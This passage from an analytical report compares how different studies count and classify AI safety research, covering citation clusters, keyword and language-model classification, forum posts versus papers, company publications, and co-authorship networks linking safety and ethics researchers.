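Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and monitoring started with almost no papers.

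The small counts may understate how many papers deal with a subject because each paper has only one subdomain. If one interpretability paper in 20 dealt with deception, that would be about 33 papers, nearly as many as the scheming subdomain contains. A paper testing whether a chatbot gives useful advice on growing a virus might count as a dangerous-capability evaluation instead of biorisk. The biorisk count includes only the three papers for which the model selected biorisk as the best label, and other papers may deal with the subject too.

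### How much of it concerns catastrophe

None of the 17 subdomains is called catastrophic risk, so counting research on it requires deciding which subdomains to add together. The groupings below are examples, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Subdomains counted | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations, biorisk, control, model organisms | 106 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
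| Adding scalable oversight, monitoring, agent foundations, strategy and forecasting | 358 | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| Adding interpretability and alignment training | 1,472 | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Adding all the rest | 2,328 | 100% | 4.2% |

The top row covers research that is, almost by definition, about AI systems that could do serious harm or turn against their operators. Few people would object to including this research, but the row leaves out a lot. For example, someone who fears that advanced AI will deceive its makers has an obvious reason to study how models work inside, but that research would count as interpretability.

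The share of safety papers that address catastrophic risk depends most on how interpretability and alignment training are classified, since together they make up 48 percent of the papers. There is a reasonable case for including them, because many proposals for preventing a catastrophe need some way to inspect or shape an AI system's goals. But both kinds of research have plenty of other uses. An engineer might examine a model's internal states to find a bug, and a company might train a chatbot to follow instructions because customers would otherwise stop paying for it. Counting all of this research as work on catastrophic risk gives a share of at least 63 percent, while counting none of it gives at most 52 percent.

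The census team considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk, which would have avoided the need to group papers by subdomain. It left the score out because it found that language models judged this relevance poorly and that people's judgements could be contradictory too. The seven-point rubric can't replace such a score, because a paper on stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, for example, might be entirely about safety and have nothing to do with human extinction.

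### Reading motive from an abstract

Another approach is to count the papers whose authors were trying to prevent a catastrophe, but an abstract may not reveal that motive. Suppose two teams each publish a method for checking whether a language model's stated reasons match the calculations behind its answer. Their abstracts could be almost identical even if one team worries about future systems that hide their plans and the other works for a bank that has to explain its loan decisions to a regulator.

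Authors also write abstracts for reviewers. A researcher who is worried about human extinction may leave it out because it would sound odd at a machine learning conference, and one who isn't worried may mention it to please a funder. A human or machine classifier has only the resulting text to work from.

Riedel and Deibel tried to count research by its motive in their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (December 2020). "TAI" stands for transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors compare organisations by their research output. The first version had about 930 items. Some 360 of these were papers, books and reports from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

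Riedel and Deibel included a work only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well and contributed something substantial to that challenge. It didn't have to mention transformative AI. They applied a counterfactual test, excluding a paper if somebody would probably have written it even without any concern about transformative AI. They admitted that judging motivation was inherently subjective, but thought that without the test they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples and far too many others that were merely relevant.

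The test was hard to apply consistently. The first version included AugMix, a method by Dan Hendrycks and others for making image classifiers more reliable, but left out a paper on common image corruptions that Hendrycks published the same year. The omitted paper had four times as many citations. A researcher who noticed this said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, and suspected that the compilers had relied on an organisation's reputation because they had to judge motive.

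Riedel replied that both papers were borderline and that he would probably drop most of DeepMind's similar papers as well. He also explained that by "motivation" he didn't mean the authors' altruism. He meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI. So there are at least three things that a count by motive might measure:

- what the authors hoped to achieve;
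- whether the paper would exist without concern about advanced AI;
- how promising the topic is for making advanced AI safe.

The same paper can pass one of these standards and fail another. For example, a mathematician's paper on how machines might reason about copies of themselves, written purely out of curiosity, fails the first standard but may pass the third.

The counterfactual test can exclude most new papers on a topic once the topic becomes popular. The same researcher gave the example of verification, which tries to prove that a neural network will behave correctly for a whole range of inputs. If only a few people at a safety organisation worked on it, their papers would probably pass the test. Once many academics work on it for their own reasons, most new papers would exist anyway, so they fail. Safety researchers who persuade the rest of the field to work on their problem would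 therefore shrink the count of safety research. By 2026 this could apply to much interpretability research.

The census provides a cruder indicator of motive. Its team searched the full texts of the roughly 2,300 safety papers it could retrieve for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and verified links in about 600. These make up about 26 percent of safety papers, or 1.1 percent of all papers the conferences accepted. Links were found in 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 (16 percent) in 2026. The search is more likely to miss links than to report false ones, and the team estimates that it missed around 10 percent of affiliations.

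The number of these papers, however, is not a reliable measure of how many authors worry about catastrophic risk. The list includes Google DeepMind, which appears on 107 of the papers and employs people with varied reasons for their research. A doctoral student who is worried about AI but has an ordinary university grant would not appear among the linked papers. The funding data have the same weakness. Open Philanthropy, whose support is acknowledged in 120 papers, is known for its concern about catastrophic risk, but a grant is clearer evidence of the funder's aims than of the researcher's.

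### The cluster that CSET left out

Toner and Acharya's count of technical safety research omitted some of the best-known writing on catastrophic risk. During their search they found cluster #54141, a group of 1,268 papers on the future of AI. Its four most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988).

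The cluster is an odd mixture. Kurzweil's popular book predicts that machines will overtake human intelligence within a few decades, and Toner and Acharya note that many AI researchers are sceptical of it. Toner and Acharya also think many papers cite Moravec for his observation that computers find abstract thought easier than seeing or walking, which has little to do with danger. The rest of the cluster included philosophy of intelligence, public attitudes to AI and a small amount of technical safety research.

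They estimated that 41 percent of the papers were relevant to safety, just above their 40 percent threshold, though with a margin of error of 10 points the true figure could easily have been below it. But the cluster failed an earlier test because fewer than half its papers were AI papers, so they left it out of the main count and described it in an appendix.

The requirement for AI papers makes sense for keeping out clusters about medicine or engineering. But CSET's method for recognising AI papers was trained on technical papers from arXiv, and a philosopher's argument about superintelligence may not look much like those. The rule was therefore likely to remove research on catastrophic risk by philosophers, economists or futurists. Toner and Acharya were open about their focus on technical research, so this isn't a mistake in their method, but it makes their topic shares a poor guide to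 how much attention catastrophic risk received.

Including the cluster would have raised the total from 15,197 papers to 16,465, and safety's share of AI research from 0.80 to 0.87 percent. About 520 of the added papers would have been relevant, or 4 percent of all the relevant papers in the nine clusters. The effect on the overall share is tiny, but a count presented as a picture of technical AI safety would at least have included "Concrete Problems", the paper that helped define the field's technical problems.

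"Concrete Problems" ended up beside Kurzweil because the algorithm uses citations to put each paper in one place. A researcher who cites it in an introduction, as background on why AI might be dangerous, may well cite Bostrom in the same sentence. Enough such citations can pull a technical paper towards the general literature on risk and away from the technical research it inspired.

### Forum posts and missing preprints

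Much writing on catastrophic risk never becomes a journal article or conference paper. Riedel and Deibel's database shows how much the choice of format can matter, even when the people counting and the definition stay the same. They counted technical safety research in 2019 and 2020 in three ways:

| Technical safety research included | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and similar formats, safety organisations only | 73 | 50 | −32% |
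| Papers and similar formats, all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Blog posts and other web content as well | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Measured only by safety organisations' papers, the field shrank by a third in a year. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. They suggested that the pandemic might have contributed, or that researchers might have moved towards blog posts. They also noted that recent papers are harder to find, because organisations take time to list them and many review articles predate them. The increase in the last row is also uncertain, because a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper and their selection of posts was haphazard.

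The database lists 92 technical works in traditional formats for 2019, despite its strict test of motive, while the census found nine safety papers at its three conferences that year. The two projects would classify some papers differently, and the census may have missed some safety papers. But most of the research that Riedel and Deibel had in mind probably appeared outside those conferences, as preprints, reports or papers at other venues.

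*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) included forum posts from the start. (An earlier version was called *Understanding AI alignment research*.) The main analysis compared 707 arXiv papers with 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss work in progress. It grouped papers and posts with similar text, so a post could join a group even if nobody had cited it.

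They used SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and one can treat each list as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. They then applied an algorithm called k-means. It starts with a chosen number $k$ of centres, assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make this sum small:

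$$W(k) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert x_i - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of text $i$ and $\mu_c$ is the centre of cluster $c$. With more clusters, $W$ can always be made smaller, and it reaches zero when every text has a cluster to itself. Researchers therefore often plot $W$ against $k$ and look for the "elbow", the point after which another cluster brings little improvement. For Kirchner and colleagues this gave five clusters, which they named after skimming the articles and looking at the most prolific authors in each:

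- agent alignment, about AI systems that take actions in an environment;
- alignment foundations, about the basic concepts and theory of the field;
- tool alignment, about systems such as language models that turn an input into an output;
- AI governance, about how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI;
- value alignment, about learning what people want and preventing AI from acting against it.

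Most of the research in the alignment foundations cluster was on the Alignment Forum. According to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the team's own summary of the study, this cluster contained most of the seminal work in the field. It was largely disconnected from the more applied clusters, and its authorship was more concentrated in a few people than that of any other cluster.

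A study that excluded forum posts would have missed most of one of the five main groups. Agent foundations, the census subdomain closest to that group, accounts for 27 of 2,328 safety papers at conferences, which gives a rough idea of how much of the group's work appears there.

Some of the separation between clusters may come from writing style. Forum posts often open with a question or a joke, which is rare in arXiv abstracts. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that differences in format affect the positions SPECTER assigns, so "alignment foundations" might partly be a cluster of texts that read like forum posts. The study would be more convincing on this point if someone rewrote a sample of the posts as standard abstracts and checked whether they stayed in the same cluster.

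The team ran into the same puzzle as Riedel and Deibel. Its first data showed fewer arXiv papers on alignment after 2020, while the forum was growing fast. This happened because the team had taken its papers from lists, including the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database. Most of the lists dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody had updated them.

To find the missing papers, the team trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the papers they cite, which is difficult because cited papers are often on neighbouring subjects. They ran it on arXiv's main AI category and added the papers that scored above 75 percent. With these included, the number of arXiv papers also showed rapid growth in recent years. The added papers filled some of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment, so the theorists may be less isolated than the first map showed. The original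 clusters still occupied distinct regions of the new map, although the team did not rerun k-means on the larger collection.

A count that includes forum posts still misses some research. Kirchner and colleagues note that researchers may leave some important topics undocumented because the information could be dangerous, and that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about. Arb Research tries to include early and obscure projects in its survey of research agendas, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), but acknowledges that it mostly finds work on problems people can already write papers about.

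### What three AI companies published

AI companies can study the most advanced systems before anyone else, so IAPS applied its narrow definition of safety research to papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The review includes papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 that appeared on a company's website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation.

For the review, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams searched the companies' websites by hand. They also used a program to search arXiv for papers with relevant words in their titles, and checked the results. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the category that fitted best, using a language model as a second check.

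The table's last column gives the share of the 2026 census that falls in the most similar subdomain or pair of subdomains. The matches are approximate.

| IAPS category | Papers | Share | Closest census share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | 27% (alignment training, scalable oversight) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | 28% (interpretability) |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | 25% (adversarial robustness, red-teaming) |
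| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | 2% (dangerous-capability evaluations) |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | No close match |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | No close match |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | No close match |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | No close match |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | 0.2% (model organisms) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | 2% (multi-agent safety) |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | 0.4% (control) |

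Enhancing human feedback covers ways of using people's judgements to train AI, especially when its answers are hard for people to assess. In debate, for example, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. Unlearning means removing a model's ability to do certain dangerous tasks. Safety by design includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave in certain ways.

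The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to testing for dangerous capabilities than conference authors did. This is plausible, since a company has to decide whether its own model is safe to release. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because nine papers is a small number and the two studies cover different years.

Grouping causes the same difficulty here as in the census. All 80 papers concern large-scale risk under the definition, but only 13 (16 percent) fall under safety evaluations, power-seeking or model organisms. The largest category includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that began as a safety technique and also makes chatbots more helpful. IAPS accepts that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research.

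The first version of the review reported only 61 papers and three empty categories because a fault in the program left out relevant arXiv papers. The team corrected this on 25 September 2024, adding 19 papers, almost a quarter of the final total, and reducing the number of empty categories to two. The correction shows how much missed papers can affect the results for small categories. IAPS still has a web page with the old figures.

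Even the corrected zeros don't show that the companies did no relevant work. DeepMind, for instance, had published research on how AI systems interact, but IAPS found none that was specifically about safety. The review also excludes unpublished work and anything a company shared in a form other than a paper. Companies may keep research private because it would help competitors build more capable systems or be useful to foreign governments, or because nobody wanted to write it up.

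Secrecy probably affects some categories more than others. IAPS considers mechanistic interpretability fairly safe to publish, whereas some robustness research could help attackers defeat a company's defences. The published counts, 19 papers on interpretability and 10 on robustness, may therefore exaggerate the difference in effort. To allow for unpublished work, IAPS also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. It concluded that companies were unlikely to gain much more incentive to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. This conclusion is consistent with the low numbers of published papers in those three categories, although it doesn't measure how much research is hidden. IAPS did not include the control of untrusted AIs in this conclusion, even though that category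 also had no papers.

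## Separating safety from ethics and trustworthy AI

Researchers who count safety papers disagree about whether to include work on fairness, explainability and accountability. ETO counts work on bias and explainability as safety research. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, safety is one dimension of "responsible AI", alongside fairness, privacy, explainability and others. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) treats safety and ethics as separate fields and measures how often researchers from the two fields write papers together.

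### The same problem in two fields

Suppose a bank's software rejects too many qualified applicants from poor districts. A safety researcher might say the bank gave the software the wrong objective, and look for a better one. An ethics researcher might trace the rejections to decades of unequal lending and ask who chose the objective and whether applicants had any say in it. Roytburg and Miller draw a similar distinction. They say safety research grew out of philosophical writing about superintelligence and the agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", while ethics research drew on critical theory and the social study of technology.

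Explainability matters to both AI safety and AI ethics. An engineer wants to understand how a bank's model works to find hidden faults, and a rejected applicant wants a reason they can challenge. Accountability concerns who must answer for harm, which is largely a legal and institutional question. A count limited to technical methods will therefore tend to include papers on explainability and leave out those on accountability.

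Some ethics researchers argue that worrying about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. People who see safety and ethics as competitors have a reason to count them separately, but combining them would help show how much research aims to prevent any kind of AI harm.

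The table compares five ways of classifying these topics. CSET's study of trustworthy AI took its terms from a risk framework by NIST, the American standards agency.

| Who counted | Fairness and bias | Explainability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Safety | Safety | Safety, if it affects how a system behaves |
| Roytburg and Miller | Ethics | Safety | Ethics |
| Stanford HAI | Separate topic in responsible AI | Grouped with transparency | In the framework, but without a count |
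| CSET | Part of trustworthy AI, beside safety | Part of trustworthy AI, beside safety | Part of trustworthy AI, beside safety |
| The 2026 census | Grouped with ethics | Grouped with truthfulness and reliability | No class named for it |

### Sorting papers by their words

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four machine learning conferences, five language processing venues, and three conferences on ethics or safety. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and found at least one in 11,831 papers. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select from titles and abstracts the 6,442 papers whose main contribution was to either field.

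The instructions also told Gemini to label each paper it kept as safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller based their own labels on the keywords instead. If a paper matches $k_S$ safety keywords and $k_E$ ethics keywords, its score is

$$s = \frac{k_S}{k_S + k_E}$$

A paper with a score of 1 is "pure" safety, one with a score of 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Authors were scored in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers.

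The keyword lists put closely related work on different sides. "Explainability" and "interpretability" are safety keywords, but "transparency" and "trustworthy AI" are ethics keywords. Two papers on the same way of explaining a model's decisions could therefore end up in different fields because of one word. The lists can also blur the line. "Testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, so a paper on detecting hate speech, an ethics keyword, becomes mixed if its abstract mentions validation. (The appendix prints only about 80 keywords for each field and doesn't explain why there are fewer than the stated totals.)

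Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers: 75 about safety, 75 about ethics and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety list matched 91 percent of the safety papers and the ethics list matched 80 percent of the ethics papers. But the false positive rates were 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics, so they added Gemini.

Those false positive rates are hard to reconcile with the main search, where only 13 percent of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword. If the false matches came mainly from the other field, with ethics papers matching safety keywords and safety papers matching ethics keywords, far more than 9.5 percent of the final papers should have been mixed. The test may have used a looser matching rule than the search.

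Two annotators also checked 120 of Gemini's decisions by hand. They agreed with each other on 111 papers, and one agreed with Gemini on 109 and the other on 113. The paper reports the agreement between annotators as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but this must be the raw agreement rate (111/120), because kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The check covered only whether a paper belonged in the collection. Neither test shows whether the final safety, ethics and mixed labels were right.

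### How often authors stay within their field

In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a link joins two researchers who have written a paper together. Homophily is the fraction of links that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara work on safety, while Dev and Eli work on ethics. Ana, Ben and Cara have all written papers with one another, Dev has written one with Eli, and Cara has written one with Dev. Four of the five links are within a group, so homophily is 80 percent. If two groups were equally large and links formed at random, homophily would be about 50 percent.

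Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1 percent among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5 percent were with another safety author, and the figure for ethics authors was 68.2 percent. When they removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, overall homophily rose to 90.7 percent.

They don't explain how they treated links to mixed authors, but their percentages give a clue. Let $SS$ and $EE$ be the numbers of links within safety and within ethics, and $SE$ the number between them. For every 100 links between the fields, the separate figures for safety and ethics imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Overall homophily is then

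$$\frac{SS + EE}{SS + EE + SE} = \frac{277 + 214}{277 + 214 + 100} \approx 83.1\%$$

This matches the published result and excludes a third category of links to mixed authors. But a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would count towards both of their scores. So every link between the fields must involve at least one mixed author. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to whichever field had the larger share of their keywords. If so, the 83.1 percent can't describe collaboration among people the paper calls "exclusively focused" on one field.

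### Whether the field is divided

A more basic problem with the author network is that co-authors' labels will tend to match even if nobody prefers one field, because authors get their labels from their papers and co-authors share at least one paper.

For example, suppose that everyone writes three papers, that each paper is about safety or ethics at random, and that an author belongs to the field of most of their papers. Two co-authors share one safety paper and have no other papers in common. Each of them is a safety author unless both of their other papers are about ethics, so the probability is 3/4. The probability that their labels match is

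$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 62.5\%$$

Homophily would be 62.5 percent in this imaginary field, although its authors choose their topics at random. If the two co-authors shared two of their three papers, it would be 75 percent.

Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two null models, which show what to expect if the divide had no effect. One shuffled the labels among authors, and the other rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links. Homophily was significantly higher in the observed network than in either model. But both changes break the connection between an author's label and the papers they share with co-authors, so the models probably underestimate how much homophily to expect without the divide. A better null model would shuffle the labels among papers and then recalculate each author's label.

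Their second network avoids this problem. It links papers that share an author. Homophily was 71.2 percent, lower than in the author network but still well above 50 percent. I find this better evidence of a divide, although only 46.5 percent of the links involving a safety paper were with another safety paper. Random linking between two equal groups would give about 33 percent, so authors tend to stay in one field, but many also write for the other.

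The counts of mixed authors also suggest that the divide is only partial. Among authors with two or more papers in the collection, 51 percent are mixed, meaning they have used both vocabularies, compared with 9 percent of those with one paper. If authors with two papers had picked them at random from the whole collection, about 59 percent would be mixed, and the share would be higher for authors with more papers. The actual share is lower, so authors do specialise.

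Differences in vocabulary could still explain part of the remaining divide. This measure counts the papers of a researcher who always writes "explainability" as safety and those of a colleague who prefers "transparency" as ethics. Roytburg and Miller could test this by repeating the analysis with Gemini's labels, which depend on a paper's main topic. Some separation is normal because researchers specialise in most fields, so it would also help to measure homophily between two other neighbouring topics, such as robustness and interpretability.

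The choice of venues may also have affected the network. Two conferences on ethics and society, AIES and FAccT, supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while the only other specialist conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. The collection includes no large alignment conference, which would have added another community to the network.

### The people who connect the two fields

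Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then counted how many of these chains ran through the researchers with the most co-authors.

| Authors with the most co-authors | Observed share of paths | With shuffled labels | With rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
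| Top 1 percent | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5 percent | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 1 percent, about 46 people, are on more than half of the paths. They would be on nearly as many if the safety and ethics labels were unrelated to authors' positions in the network. Most of the concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific people connecting many groups. Only the remaining difference, about five percentage points, can be due to how safety and ethics authors are arranged in the network.

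The paper also describes these connections as fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1 percent drops to zero when 100 leading authors are removed. The share also drops to zero in both null models, so this result is little evidence of a fragility specific to safety and ethics.

Distances in the co-authorship network also show a modest divide between safety and ethics. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connect 23.6 percent of pairs of safety authors, 16.9 percent of mixed pairs (one author from each field), and 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors. Mixed pairs are slightly more likely to be connected this closely than pairs of ethics authors, so ethics seems to be a loose collection of groups rather than one tight community.

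Roytburg and Miller stress that 16.9 percent is below the 21.5 percent they found with shuffled labels. But shuffling labels only among the pure safety and pure ethics authors should have given a result close to the average for all pairs, roughly 18.5 percent. The 21.5 percent figure may be higher because the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more connections. If so, the true gap would be less than half as large as the published one.

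### A network of 200 safety papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 post by social science doctoral students, maps collaboration within safety research. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. More than 95 percent of the authors belong to a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions with the most papers, but they collaborated less widely than leading universities. Authors with different affiliations on different papers made up fewer than 10 percent of the total but over 60 percent of the best-connected quarter of authors.

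This is consistent with the finding of a divide between safety and ethics. The five researchers in the example above also form one connected network, although their homophily is 80 percent. The students looked for papers that practitioners regard as the core of safety research, so their network can't show how far ethics researchers are from that core.

The students gave each pair of co-authors on a paper with $n$ authors a weight of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so that papers with many authors would not dominate the network. The correction is only partial, because a two-author paper gives each author a total weight of 1, while a 101-author paper gives each author 100 links of weight 0.1, for a total of 10.

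The students chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and adding others from social media, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and searches for prominent researchers. They checked their selection against four reading lists. Commenters objected that 200 papers was too few, and one pointed out that MATS, a research training programme, had alone contributed to about 185 papers. The same commenter suggested that universities might look central because fellows at such programmes have mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this needed checking, since fellows may also list their university as their affiliation.

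Searching for prominent researchers probably also affected the result. A researcher with several papers in the corpus connects all their co-authors, so a sample that favours such people is likely to form one large network. The students had considered numerical criteria but worried that keywords would distort a fragmented field. They plan to compare their results with those from a larger, less selective corpus.

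### Trustworthy AI across the Map of Science

Citation clusters offer another way to look for boundaries, since they do not require anyone to sort authors into two camps. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, searched 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms based on NIST's framework, including safety, fairness and accountability. They found 322,209 papers, or 14 percent. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, CSET then counted how many citation clusters contained an AI paper with each term:

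| Term | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 |
| Safety | 9,120 |
| Robustness | 8,758 |
| Bias | 7,334 |
| Interpretability | 4,070 |
| Transparency | 1,867 |
| Explainability | 1,802 |
| Fairness | 958 |
| Accountability | 608 |

CSET concluded that reliability, safety and robustness are concerns across much of AI research, while terms such as fairness and explainability belong to more specific research areas. This is plausible for reliability and robustness, which researchers often use to describe how well a method works. But reliability, safety and robustness were also the most common terms in the papers, and a common term will appear in more clusters than a rare one even if its use is just as concentrated in particular research areas.

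The double meaning of "safety" is another problem. Probasco and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 that used the word, and about half concerned AI that makes something else safer. Similarly, nearly two-thirds of the 50 abstracts used "bias" in a technical sense, such as the "weights and biases" inside a neural network. Widespread use of these words is therefore weak evidence of equally widespread concern about dangerous or unfair AI.

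CSET also identified 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the terms. Six were about adversarial attacks, and others covered explainable AI, algorithmic fairness, gender bias in language models and several kinds of privacy. Safety was the most common term in only one, which was about testing neural networks. On this map, trustworthy AI research looks more like a group of specialisms than two separate fields. Fairness has its own cluster, but so do explainability and adversarial attacks, which many studies count as safety.

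Vocabulary also changed within clusters. From about 2017, the share of papers using at least one of the terms rose from 25 to 57 percent in the main cluster on adversarial attacks and from 42 to 63 percent in the main cluster on explainable AI. The broad subjects stayed the same, but a keyword search would find a larger share of the later papers.

CSET's observatory later noted that the 18 clusters contained 29,858 articles from the previous five years, nearly the same as the roughly 30,000 safety articles in the first edition of its Almanac. But the two sets differ in content, because several of the clusters are about privacy-preserving methods, most of which the Almanac's definition excludes.

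Probasco, Curlee and Toney (2024), in *Trust Issues*, compared policy documents with research papers and found agreement on six concepts (accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency), which did not include safety.

### Counting responsible AI by topic

Stanford HAI used keywords to count responsible AI papers at AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. The total rose from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025.

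| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 | 23% |
| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 462 | 13% |
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 | 14% |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 248 | 33% |

The counts for the four topics in 2025 add up to 1,756, which is 235 more than the total number of papers, because a paper can count under more than one topic. For example, a paper on whether a safety filter wrongly blocks some dialects can count under both safety and fairness.

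Transparency and explainability was the largest topic in 2023, but security and safety overtook it in 2024. Stanford HAI calls security and safety the fastest-growing topic. That topic added the most papers, but privacy grew by a larger percentage, partly because it was recovering from a fall the year before.

The country figures need more checking. The American count fell by exactly half, from 788 papers in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the Chinese count rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers this consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. But China's increase of 490 papers is twice the increase in the total. I would rule out a change in how the team assigned papers to countries before treating the reversal as real.

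The keywords also seem to miss a good deal of safety research. The 2026 census left out fairness and ordinary reliability but still counted 744 safety papers in 2025 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Stanford HAI counted 641 papers on security and safety at those three conferences and three others.

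## How classification choices change the totals

No two of the main counts of AI safety research use the same combination of definition, publications and years. They also differ in the denominator they use, whether they classify papers individually or by cluster, and how many labels they allow per paper.

| Study | Corpus | Years | What counts as safety | Method | Safety share | Largest topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
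| Juric and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar | 1985–2019 | AI that benefits humans, including ethics and policy | 13 keyword queries | None given | Interpretability (main source of growth) |
| Toner and Acharya | Map of Science | Up to 2021 | Three technical topics | Citation clusters | 0.8% | Robustness, 40% |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Scopus, Web of Science | Up to November 2023 | Papers that state a need for safe AI | Keywords, then hand screening | None given | Noise and outliers, 23% of entries |
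| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | 1995–June 2025 | The label itself | Two search phrases | None given | — |
| IAPS | Three AI companies | January 2022–July 2024 | Work on large-scale risk | Website and arXiv searches | None given | Enhancing human feedback, 39% |
| ETO | 280 million articles | 2019–2024 | Any unintended or harmful AI behaviour | Trained classifier | About 3% | — |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | Safety as distinct from ethics | Keywords and a language model | 2.8% | — |
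| *Whose Safety?* | 10 conferences | 2020–2025 | Work on highly capable systems | Language model | 3.1% (6.4% in 2025) | — |
| The 2026 census | 3 conferences | 2019–2026 | Frontier AI and misalignment | Language model | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) | Interpretability, 28% |

The 2.8 and 3.1 percent are safety papers divided by all papers in each corpus.

### Different years

ETO defines AI safety more broadly than the 2026 census but reports a much lower share, about 3 percent against 8.3 percent. Most of this gap comes from the dates. Three quarters of the census's safety papers appeared in 2025 or 2026, and ETO's current data stop at 2024. From 2019 to 2024, the years ETO covers, the census has 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9 percent. Over the same years, therefore, ETO's broader definition gives the larger share, as expected.

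The remaining gap can't be attributed to the definition alone, because ETO also covers thousands of journals and smaller conferences. The safety share also depends heavily on the years counted. In the census, it was 0.7 percent for 2019 to 2022, less than a tenth of the 2026 figure.

### Different definitions

The totals that Roytburg and Miller published make it possible to keep the same 102,329 papers and change only the rule for counting them.

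| Papers counted | Number | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety or ethics keyword | 11,831 | 11.6% |
| Those that the language model Gemini kept | 6,442 | 6.3% |
| Safety papers and mixed papers | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| Safety papers only | 2,874 | 2.8% |

The largest share in the table is four times the smallest. Screening with a language model, Gemini, excluded 46 percent of the papers that matched a keyword.

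*Whose Safety?* describes its definitions as its main design decision, because its language models do not learn from the data what counts as safety. Its safety class covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A separate reliability class covers work on robustness, uncertainty and explanation for "narrow or deployed models". Two papers on the same problem can therefore fall into different classes because they study different systems. For example, a method for finding which inputs drive a model's answer would count as reliability research if the researchers tested it on a medical image classifier, and as safety research if they tested it on a frontier chatbot.

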